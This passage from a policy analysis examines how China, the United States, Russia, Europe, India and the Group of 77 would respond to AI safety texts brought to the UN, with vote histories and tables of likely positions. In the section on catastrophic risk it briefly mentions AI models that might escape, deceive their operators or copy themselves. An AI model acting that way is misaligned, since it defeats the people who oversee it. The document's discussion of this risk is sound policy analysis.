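In July 2025 the World AI Conference in Shanghai published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), which contains no complaint about exclusive groups. It focuses more on where countries should cooperate. Its section on the Global Digital Compact calls on them to "take the U.N. as the main channel" and to support the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. But the plan also supports standards work at ISO and IEC, which are not UN bodies, so the UN is evidently not the only channel it endorses.

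A year later, Xi used looser language about the UN. In his Shanghai speech of 17 July 2026, he asked countries to "practice true multilateralism and recognize the important role of the United Nations" (Xi 2026, *Full text*). He also asked them to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above others'. In October his foreign minister, Wang Yi, spoke more strongly of upholding the UN's core position in global governance, according to Lianhe Zaobao.

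China objected more broadly to the San Francisco Declaration. On 16 November 2026 a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry whether the declaration would affect the coming meeting between Xi and Trump. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive small circles in the field (Jiemian, *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理，不应当搞封闭排他小圈子*, 2026). She did not limit this objection to groups that obstruct others, so as worded it could apply to a group simply because it is closed.

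Mao had used almost the same phrase in May about the Quad, a partnership between the United States, India, Japan and Australia (Khaliq, 2026, *China warns US, India, Japan, Australia against ‘bloc confrontation’*). The objection is a standing part of Chinese diplomacy, so a sponsor should not assume from it that Beijing has studied and rejected a particular AI text.

### Three claims in one complaint

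Chinese officials combine three claims that have different consequences at the UN.

The first is a procedural objection that a few countries have no right to make rules for everyone. At the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in 2025, Chinese diplomats argued that a few countries must not monopolize the development and governance of AI (China's delegation to the OPCW, *中国代表团在禁化武组织第110届执理会议题9“新兴技术”下所作发言*). *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, similarly argued that AI governance "cannot be defined and limited by a few countries". China makes this claim on behalf of all states but seems to apply it mainly to groups that leave China out. In 2019 it joined the AI principles of the G20, which is also a small group.

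The second claim is about content, most clearly the denial of technology. In April 2026 the Foreign Ministry told the United States to stop "technological coercion" after American accusations about AI laboratories' intellectual property (Xinhua, *China urges US to stop technological coercion*, 2026). In July ministry spokesperson Lin Jian opposed "technological blockade" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026*).

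China's objection to human-rights conditions is harder to find in these documents. The 2023 Initiative lists democracy and freedom among "humanity's common values", but it gives every country equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever its "social system", and asks for respect for differences in national policies. This suggests that China would accept general references to rights and democracy, but would resist a text that made a country's political system a condition for receiving technology or taking part in decisions.

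The third claim is about venue, and holds that countries should do most of this work at the UN.

If a sponsor put a small group's text to the General Assembly, only China's objection to the content would keep its full force. The objection to the venue would no longer apply, because the Assembly is the venue China asked for. The objection to the procedure would lose most of its force, because China could propose amendments and vote alongside every other member. It would keep some force if the resolution endorsed the text by name, because delegates could accept or reject the group's wording but not change it. Restating the ideas in a new draft would therefore put China in a more awkward position, because its diplomats could no longer complain about small circles and would have to say which paragraphs they disliked.

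### China's likely position on each text

The ratings below apply to the forms in which each text might reach the UN. "Stated" means China has taken the position publicly, and "inferred" means the position follows from what China has said or done on related matters.

| Text | Content China might dispute | Likely position | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima Code, endorsed by name | G7 authorship, "democratic values" | Oppose | Inferred |
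| Hiroshima testing action, restated | Little | Amend, then support | Inferred |
| Seoul commitments, as duties of states | Common risk limits, foreign inspection | Amend | Inferred |
| The Network's testing methods | Access to unreleased models | Support | Partly stated |
| Bletchley's warning about catastrophic harm | None | Support | Partly stated |
| Chip controls | Denial of technology | Oppose | Stated |
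| Narrow Council resolution on biological weapons | Anything resembling an export control | Amend, or abstain if that fails | Inferred |
| Broad Council resolution on licences | Limits on the right to develop AI | Abstain | Inferred, with low confidence |

China has little reason to dispute most of the Hiroshima Code. Its 2023 Initiative called for testing based on levels of risk, and for AI that people can review, monitor and trace. China also accepted "democratic values" in the G20 principles, though it is a member of the G20. Endorsing the Code by name would mean asking China to approve a document from a group it cannot join. Chinese companies also cannot use the OECD's reporting framework, which gives China a fair complaint, since it has demanded "equal rules for all countries".

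A sponsor could avoid much of this by having the Assembly take note of the Code in the preamble. Chinese diplomats could let that pass without giving up their principle.

The evidence of China's position on the Seoul commitments comes mostly from companies. Three Chinese developers signed them, and 17 Chinese companies adopted a domestic set that left out the promise to stop. But Xi has since called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. A duty of conduct would let China do this through its own agencies. China would probably try to remove any common limit on risk from the text or make it subject to national law. It would find foreign inspectors even harder to accept because it puts so much weight on sovereignty.

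Testing methods are the most promising area. In the Action Plan, China proposed sharing information on AI safety risks and building "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment". Under mutual recognition, countries would accept each other's test results, which is more ambitious than the Network's eight general principles. Singer and colleagues saw the creation of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the safety institutes, as a sign that China would discuss frontier AI outside the UN, the venue it has traditionally preferred.

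China is also discussing AI safety directly with the United States. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said the two governments would look for ways to share methods of testing advanced systems and to warn each other about safety problems, VOA reported. In September, Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, had discussed an emergency channel for serious incidents, but it was not yet operating. Other governments could reasonably ask why rules agreed between two countries would be any more legitimate than the G7's. China can answer that an emergency channel binds only the two governments that use it, but this answer would be weaker if they later presented their testing methods as a standard for everyone.

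China signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, and Xi's warning in Shanghai about "loss of control" makes Chinese support for a similar Assembly text more likely. Chinese diplomats would probably ask for more on capacity-building. They might also test American support for the text by proposing to add Xi's sentence about overstretching national security, which the United States would take as an attack on its export controls.

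China has made its opposition to chip controls explicit. It has already rejected the American rule on rented computing power, and Science and Technology Daily called the San Francisco Declaration a "blockading" of the supply chain. The newspaper also argued that excluding China would raise costs, slow innovation and lose American companies their Chinese customers. That argument rests on American interests, so it would fail if Washington thought the security gain outweighed these drawbacks.

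If a register of large computing clusters applied equally to all countries, China would most likely want to amend it before deciding whether to accept it. China has called for "a unified computing power standard system", and inspectors would need a common unit like this to compare American and Chinese clusters. But the Action Plan presents the standard as part of building infrastructure, so it is weak evidence that China would disclose its own clusters.

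The 2023 Initiative also calls on countries to work together against the misuse of AI by terrorists and organized criminals, which is close to the purpose of the narrow Security Council draft. Fu Cong's complaint to the Council about monopolies suggests that he would look hard for export controls hidden in the draft. If the sponsor refused to remove any he found, China would probably abstain, because it would struggle to justify vetoing a measure against biological terrorism to the developing countries whose support it seeks.

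China's position on the broad draft is the hardest to predict. China could oppose international limits on training by citing its claim that all countries have an equal right to develop AI. But the United States would almost certainly veto the draft, so China could abstain, or even vote in favour to embarrass Washington, without having to accept the licences. Its vote would then be weak evidence of what it would do if the draft could pass.

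### How China treats catastrophic risk

China's amendments would weaken a safety text less if Chinese leaders shared the concern behind it. The evidence that they do is mixed, but it has become stronger since 2025.

China's existing regulation mainly covers how companies use AI and what it produces. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the Shanghai conference, Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group wrote that China still imposes only modest requirements on foundation models, the general models that companies build products on. When Chinese models lagged behind American ones, officials treated their safety as a distant problem. Lu thinks officials' language has changed because Chinese models are now approaching the frontier and a country that wants to lead must address the risks that others worry about. She does not claim to know whether the change is strategic or opportunistic,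 or whether action will follow.

Another contributor, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, reads Xi's speech as a sign that regulators will fairly soon require more tests of models' capabilities before release and tighten the rules on what developers may publish. Her forecast is plausible, but a sponsor cannot yet point to a Chinese law that requires developers to test models for biological weapons risks or loss of control.

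Xi's Shanghai speech contained his first known reference to loss-of-control risks specific to AI, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, though she is cautious about what he meant. Chinese officials have used "controllable" to refer to political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. An essay published the day before the speech in the Communist Party's main theory journal treated preserving human judgment and power in general as part of human control. Western researchers more often use "loss of control" to mean that a model might escape or deceive the people who run it.

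China and the United States could both vote for "human control" with different dangers in mind. A sponsor could reduce the ambiguity by naming the AI conduct it means, such as deception or self-copying, as ministers at Seoul did. China is not listed among the countries that accepted the Seoul description, and its response to such wording would show how far the two governments agree.

Some Chinese experts worry about catastrophe. Singer and colleagues trace this concern to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, and prominent Chinese figures later joined an international statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Singer and colleagues think CnAISDA's leaders are genuinely concerned, but they are more doubtful about the government, which probably supports the association mostly to take part in international discussions. The government's immediate priority was economic growth, and the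 association gave it a voice abroad without binding rules that might slow Chinese developers.

China may have to choose between promoting open-source AI and restricting access to its models. In both the 2023 Initiative and the Shanghai speech, it encouraged developers to share AI openly, and cheap Chinese models are an important part of its appeal to developing countries. But Schaefer notes that the risks of open release grow with the models' abilities. Arcesati cites media reports that China may restrict access to some of its own models, though it is unclear whether officials fear accidents or the loss of valuable know-how. If China did restrict them, it would have to explain how its controls differed from the American ones it considers a blockade.

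### A club of China's own?

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a useful test of whether China follows the principles it applies to others. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organization headquartered in Shanghai. Its founding agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter and to AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair".

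The 29 founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization signed its treaty on 16 July 2026. They included China, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, as well as ten African and twelve Asian countries (TNW, *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Xinhua lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia among the Asian members. *China Plants The Flag* (AI Central, 2026) adds Malaysia, and lists South Africa, Ethiopia and Kenya among the African members. No G7 or EU country signed (The Business Times, *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*).

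Representatives of eight more governments (Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica) signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Growth then almost stopped, with only one more signatory by November, for a total of 38. WAICO still gained nine signatories in about four months, roughly as many as the Hiroshima Friends Group gains in a year.

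China's critics see WAICO as an attempt to build a rival bloc. Schaefer calls it a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to move developing countries onto Chinese technology. China hosts the organization, is the depositary of its founding agreement and was the first to ratify it. La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* reports that China is also running the organization during its start-up period. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars over five years, cooperation centres with six regional groupings, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. This help is useful, but it also gives the recipients a reason not to oppose China.

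Supporters see WAICO as a body for states that other groupings left out. AI Central cites an academic comparison of WAICO with fifteen existing institutions, in which none of the eight Western or like-minded ones put development at the centre of its work. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the Shanghai conference that WAICO could become a leading international institution. Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative, KBC (2026) reported. In the same speech, he said "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI, a principle that could apply to China as well as the United States.

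WAICO is more open than the G7, which does not take applications. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun has said that more countries are welcome to join WAICO. Its members can also belong to other groups. Kazakhstan is in Pax Silica, Kenya is in the Network, and Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam are in the Hiroshima Friends Group.

Comparing WAICO with the G7 favours China, though. The OECD's AI principles, the Friends Group and Pax Silica have also taken in new countries. Countries that join WAICO late accept a text that others wrote, as late joiners to those groups do. WAICO and the Hiroshima process both pass the test in the 2023 Initiative, because neither stops anyone from developing AI. On Mao's broader wording, WAICO has a better claim than the G7 but only a slightly better one than the Friends Group.

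China's claim about the UN is harder to defend. In 2023 China supported talks "within the United Nations framework" on an institution to govern AI, yet WAICO is a separate organization. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* reports that WAICO will use the UN as its central platform, and the founding agreement refers to the UN Charter. These links make cooperation with the UN likely, but they do not give the other 155 UN members a vote on what WAICO does. China makes the same complaint about Western groups.

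The two readings are compatible, because an organization can admit any state that applies and still follow its host's wishes. The members' conduct will be better evidence than the founding ceremony. If they could choose a leader or adopt a text against China's wishes, the charge that WAICO is a Chinese club would be much weaker. Schaefer would want to see a broader range of countries sign before concluding that WAICO was gaining real influence, and she notes that China's earlier attempts to create technology organizations were not especially successful.

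At WAICO's first meeting, held in Beijing in November, Iran asked for a department of AI ethics and for fair, affordable access to models and computing power, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Iranian delegates also criticized "unilateral coercive measures", the phrase China had used in 2023, and warned about military AI. These are one member's proposals, but they fit the priorities that developing countries brought to Geneva. If China took a WAICO text to the Assembly, it could start with up to 37 co-sponsors and would need about 60 more votes for a simple majority of all members. The text would probably focus much more on access to technology than on testing frontier models.

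## What the United States, Russia and others would block

China would probably try to amend most texts a sponsor might bring to the UN. The United States has lately voted against UN work on AI even when it was certain to lose. Russia supports AI resolutions on civilian matters but resists limits on military systems. A state can block a text by preventing its adoption, removing its important parts, or making sure it has no effect once adopted.

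| Form of blocking | Who can use it | What happens to the text | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | The five permanent members of the Security Council | It fails | Russia on weapons in space, April 2024 |
| Breaking consensus | Any member of the General Assembly | It goes to a vote and may still pass | The United States on the Scientific Panel's members, February 2026 |
| Weakening | Any delegation whose agreement the sponsor wants | It passes with less in it | The exclusion of military AI from resolution 79/325 |
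| Refusal by a host state | A state where frontier developers are based | It passes, but the developers carry on as before | No UN text has yet put this to the test |

How easily consensus breaks depends on the committee. According to the United Nations, the First Committee put 49 of its 63 drafts on disarmament and security to a vote in the autumn of 2025. Consensus is much more common in the Assembly as a whole, so a sponsor who presents frontier AI as a security matter is less likely to get it.

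A member can also ask for separate votes on single paragraphs. Russia said in its Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) that it had opposed a resolution on autonomous weapons as a whole and ten of its paragraphs individually. A sponsor can see from such votes which clauses a state cannot accept.

Weakening a text is harder to see because it happens before anyone votes. In the second draft of resolution 79/325, negotiators at the UN General Assembly mentioned the "non-military domain" only when describing the Global Digital Compact. They then narrowed the resolution a few words at a time. In the third draft they wrote that the resolution itself did not touch military AI, and in the fourth they also limited the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue to the non-military domain.

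The Costa Rican and Spanish diplomats leading those talks then used a silence procedure, under which a draft stands unless a delegation objects before a deadline. In a letter of 17 July, Chan Valverde (2025) and her Spanish colleague gave delegations until 1 p.m. the next day to object. The Assembly adopted the resolution more than five weeks later, which suggests that a delegation objected, though scheduling may explain part of the delay.

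### How American votes changed

| Date | Text | Result | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Resolution 78/265 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | No vote | Main sponsor |
| July 2024 | Resolution 78/311 on capacity-building, from China | No vote | Supported |
| November 2024 | Military AI, in committee | 165 to 2, with 6 abstentions | Yes |
| August 2025 | Resolution 79/325 on the Panel and the Dialogue | No vote | Let it pass |
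| Late 2025 | Military AI | Five states against | No |
| Late 2025 | AI in the command of nuclear weapons, in committee | 118 to 9 | No |
| February 2026 | Appointment of the Panel's members | 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions | Asked for the vote, then no |

The third row comes from the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, which lists only Russia and North Korea as voting against. A year later, the Trump administration reversed the American vote and joined them in opposing a similar resolution. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that American diplomats feared a "global governance regime" that would put a critical technology under centralized control. That objection would apply equally to civilian AI.

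But the United States let through the AI resolution that created the Panel and the Dialogue on 26 August 2025. It was plainly willing to stand alone that day. The same morning, it asked for a vote on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records.

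Six months later the United States voted against appointing the members of the Panel that resolution had created. The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. AP reported that she also objected to the "non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the 40 members, two of whom are American. Paraguay cast the other vote against, while American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained over a dispute that had little to do with AI: the list included a Russian expert whom it accused of a conflict of interest.

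The United States still took part in the first Global Dialogue that July. According to Tanner and colleagues, it sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. In September Trump told the Assembly that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else in AI and intended to stay ahead, as the Russian technology site CNews reported in *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). In the same speech he promised to oppose any global scheme of control.

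### Would Washington oppose texts it helped write?

The United States helped produce nearly all the candidate commitments. The Biden administration sponsored resolution 78/265, approved the Hiroshima Code with the rest of the G7 and agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. A country proposing these commitments at the United Nations might hope that the United States would be embarrassed to reject wording it had already accepted.

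The vote on military AI counts against this hope, because the administration opposed what its predecessor had supported. In February 2026 it also objected to the UN's role, and no change of wording can answer that objection. Resolution 78/265 describes AI governance as "an evolving area" that needs more discussion, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*. The present administration might agree and still deny that the UN is the place for that discussion.

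The United States joined consensus in 2025 on a resolution about information security. In its *Explanation of vote*, it accepted the new UN forum on the subject, provided it did not add "exorbitant costs". It also endorsed the New Delhi Declaration in the same month that it voted against the Panel. The administration seems willing to accept general language and some UN talks, but not a body that might gain authority over AI developers.

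A bare reaffirmation of resolution 78/265 has perhaps even odds of passing without a vote. If the sponsor added a monitoring body, annual reports or a licensing rule, the United States would be much more likely to request a vote. The Bletchley warning about catastrophic harm falls between these cases, since it creates no institution but would give other governments a reason to propose one.

A sponsor might also gain little by softening a text for Washington. The United States Mission to the United Nations explained in its *Long Form Explanation of Position with Respect to All Resolutions* (2025), which covers social and human rights texts, that it had stopped negotiating certain resolutions and simply voted against them. It called them a "performative exercise". If American diplomats treated AI texts the same way, they could vote no even after sponsors made concessions.

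The February statement leaves an opening for some AI measures. In it, the American delegate urged the UN to concentrate on its core missions and put international peace and security first among them. A measure against biological weapons made with AI fits that mission much better than a code of conduct for developers.

### Russia's resolution on the Panel and the Dialogue

On 24 November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. According to its title, the draft supports the functioning of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to 72news's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

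Russia's draft resolution has 13 paragraphs and applies only to civilian AI. The fullest account is *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), from the legal news agency RAPSI. Under the draft, governments would review the two bodies' first year and confirm the UN's central role in coordinating discussion of AI. The draft also stresses technology transfer, cultural and linguistic diversity, "digital sovereignty" and help for countries with little technology of their own, and it includes a clause on respecting human rights throughout an AI system's life. Russia wanted the Assembly to warn against the monopolization of AI by a few companies and states, a point that Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) puts first.

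None of this would require a developer to test a model or report an accident. In substance, the draft is closer to China's 2024 resolution on capacity-building than to any of the small groups' safety texts.

Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said that during the negotiations other delegations had accused Russia of starting a parallel negotiation, quoting selectively from the co-chairs' summary of the Dialogue, and giving too much attention to open-source technology. Russia says it removed the most difficult passages. The complaint about a parallel negotiation may have been the most serious, because resolution 79/325 already assigns the Dialogue's co-chairs to consult governments on common priorities. A separate intergovernmental text could settle some of these questions before companies and scientists gave their views in 2027.

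The public accounts of the text and the vote came from Russian officials, and the Russian outlets that carried them quoted no delegation that had voted against. The outlets' figures agree, but this is weak confirmation because they share a source. Chumakov's explanation, that Western states disliked giving priority to developing countries, deserves more caution than the vote count because he was defending his own draft. He also claimed that most delegations did not believe the opponents' arguments, but by his own figures only 79 of the 178 delegations that voted (44%) supported him.

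Russia's record partly explains the distrust. It opposed the resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025 but voted for the Panel's members. It accepts universal bodies for civilian AI, especially those run by governments, and uses them to complain about American companies. Russia would probably weaken a text that gave independent experts power over its decisions and vote against one that covered its armed forces.

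### What a majority of 79 can do

The vote shows that a sponsor can pass an AI resolution over Western opposition, at least in committee. Russia won by 79 votes to 57, or 58%, since abstentions do not count. It would have needed 91 votes under the two-thirds rule for important questions. Opponents of a similar text on AI and international security could demand that rule and defeat the text with the same 57 votes.

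The result was also poor by the standards of earlier AI texts. The Assembly had adopted the American and Chinese resolutions of 2024 without a vote, each with well over 100 co-sponsors. In February, 117 of the 121 members that voted on the Panel's membership were in favour. Many more members voted in November, but at least 38 of the states that had supported the Panel did not vote for a resolution named after it. They may have objected to the sponsor, the wording or the timing, but the vote totals don't show which.

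The developing countries did not all vote the same way either. The Group of 77 has more than 130 members, so at least fifty of them did not vote yes. *Парламентская газета*, the Russian parliament's newspaper, lists Brazil, Egypt, India, Iran, Qatar and China among the supporters in *В ООН одобрили российский проект резолюции по управлению ИИ*. India and Qatar had signed the San Francisco Declaration, a US-led supply-chain pact, nine days earlier. Evidently neither sees a contradiction between joining that pact and complaining at the UN about the concentration of AI.

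The majority included one state that builds frontier AI, China, but the United States, which has about five times China's computing power, almost certainly voted no. The American position matters little for this draft, because the draft contains no requests or requirements for developers. A simple majority could also define a serious incident or ask an agency to collect reports using its existing funds, and the UN could begin that work without American consent. Paying for regional testing centres from the UN budget would be harder, because Article 18 of the Charter requires a two-thirds majority on budgetary questions.

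The General Assembly can only recommend a duty to test models, and the United States would have to turn the recommendation into law. A US executive order of June 2026 rules out mandatory licensing. Tanner and colleagues also describe a security memorandum, signed three days later, that orders the government to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how it uses their products. A developer that followed a UN recommendation by restricting dangerous uses could therefore lose federal contracts if the restriction affected an American agency.

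Host states do not have complete control, however, because American developers want customers in Europe, India and Brazil, and those governments can require tests as a condition of sale. The European Union already regulates general-purpose models this way. If fifty states copied one testing rule into their own laws, companies might find it cheaper to follow the rule everywhere than to build separate products. But the rule would not reach models that companies used only internally, where much of the danger from a loss of control could arise. The United States could also retaliate through trade. Even governments that favour regulation find it hard to enforce on schedule, as the European Union did when it postponed its rules for high-risk systems by 16 months in 2026.

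### Washington and Beijing on their own

The United States rejects global rules but will negotiate with China, its one rival in AI. On 25 September 2026 it announced a dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while The Express Tribune reported that Beijing calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

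The incident channel is meant to stop an accident or a misunderstanding from becoming a security crisis. If an American model broke into a Chinese power company, for example, Washington could tell Beijing quickly that nobody had ordered an attack. The channel was still not working just before the Shenzhen summit, and VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the two sides relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Besides sharing test methods, they planned to discuss the misuse of AI.

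Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, their third meeting of the year. The clearest result was their agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The agreement is a start on military AI, which the Assembly's main AI resolutions leave out, but it falls well short of a working incident channel or an agreed test.

Bilateral talks have real advantages over a universal text:

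- A rule that both states enforced would cover most frontier development.
- Their officials can discuss secret tests that neither would show to 191 other governments.
- Neither side has to accept a UN body or win the votes of states that want something else.

The disadvantages of an understanding between the two leaders are just as clear. No other country has a vote, although an AI accident could harm people anywhere. Developers in France, Canada or the Gulf would remain outside it. The two leaders can also abandon it as easily as they made it, and each might be tempted to protect its own companies from stricter rules proposed elsewhere.

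An agreement between rivals can become universal. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other states obtained changes, including firmer promises on peaceful technology and disarmament, and the General Assembly commended the result in June 1968. If the United States and China agreed on what counts as a serious AI incident, a sponsor could bring that definition to the Assembly with the support of the two governments that are hardest to persuade. Their agreement would be much stronger evidence of consent than the Bletchley Declaration, because both governments would have made it under their present leaders and for their own use.

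### Europe, India and the Group of 77

The other powers are less likely to defeat a safety text than to change what is in it or move it to another forum.

**The United Kingdom** supports common standards but wants to pursue them through its G20 presidency in 2027. When the Assembly appointed the Panel, the British delegate asked its members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements. Britain is therefore unlikely to break consensus on a safety text. But its choice of the G20 could delay one, since other governments might wait to see what that group produces. The G20 also includes the United States, China and Russia, so Britain will meet many of the same objections there.

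Of the permanent members, France has asked for the largest UN role. But in 2025 it voted with Russia and the United States against the resolution on the risks of AI in the command of nuclear weapons. It evidently does not want universal rules to cover its own nuclear forces. France is very unlikely to veto a resolution on civilian AI safety in the Security Council.

The European Union has no vote in the Assembly, but its 27 members usually coordinate. Fifteen other countries joined the Union's statement on the Panel in February. The Union praised the consensus on resolution 79/325 and has consistently defended the Panel's scientific independence and the inclusion of companies and civil society in the Dialogue. In Geneva, its representative, Roberto Viola, warned against a race to the bottom. European states would probably support most of the safety texts and oppose wording that put governments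 in charge of the science or weakened human rights.

**India** is harder to classify. It has warned the Security Council about terrorists using AI, objected to export controls, signed the American supply-chain declaration and voted for Russia's resolution. These positions are consistent if India's aim is to keep access to technology from all sides. It would probably accept a duty to prevent misuse, but would try to remove any clause that let suppliers refuse it chips or models.

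The Group of 77 could defeat any Assembly resolution if its members voted together. When the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, Iraq spoke for the group and warned that its "considerable flexibility" did not mean it had given up its priorities, above all capacity-building and a real part in decisions. Uruguay, speaking for the group in February, regretted that anyone had called a vote on the Panel. The group prefers consensus and will bargain for it. A sponsor should expect the group's support if it offers funding and training, but many members may abstain if it offers only restrictions.

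### Which power would block which text

The table applies these records to the main candidates. "Vote" means a state would break consensus and vote no, and "refuse" means it would not impose the duty on domestic developers. "Weaken" includes amendments that add unrelated demands. Most entries are inferences from past conduct, because few governments have taken a position on these exact texts.

| Candidate | United States | Russia | China | UK, France and EU | India and Group of 77 | Main evidence |
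|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima Code, endorsed by name | Vote if the UN gets a role | Vote | Vote | Accept | Weaken | US vote on the Panel; China's objection to closed groups |
| Testing before release, restated | Vote, refuse | Weaken | Weaken | Accept | Weaken | US order of June 2026; Group of 77 statements |
| Seoul promises as duties of states | Refuse | Weaken | Weaken | Mostly accept | Weaken | US order of June 2026; Russian demand for national controls |
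| The Network's testing methods | Accept the methods, refuse guaranteed access to models | Unclear | Accept | Accept | Weaken, to add funding | US membership of the Network; dispute over British access |
| Bletchley's warning of catastrophic harm | Vote | Weaken | Accept | Accept | Weaken | US statements on global governance; China's signature |
| Shared definition of an AI incident | Weaken, or vote if a new body comes with it | Weaken | Accept | Accept | Accept | US–China incident channel; resolution 78/265 |
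| Binding chip controls against China | Accept | Veto | Veto | Divided | Oppose | Chinese statements; India's objection to export controls |
| Equal register of large computing clusters | Refuse | Weaken | Weaken | Mostly accept | Weaken, to add access to chips | Little direct evidence |
| Narrow Council resolution on biological weapons | Weaken, to remove the testing duty | Possible veto | Weaken or abstain | Accept | Accept without export controls | Trump's 2025 speech; Russia's 2024 veto; India's 2026 statement |
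| Broad Council resolution on licences | Veto | Likely veto | Probably abstain | Divided | Many would withhold support | US rejection of licensing; Russian demand for national controls |
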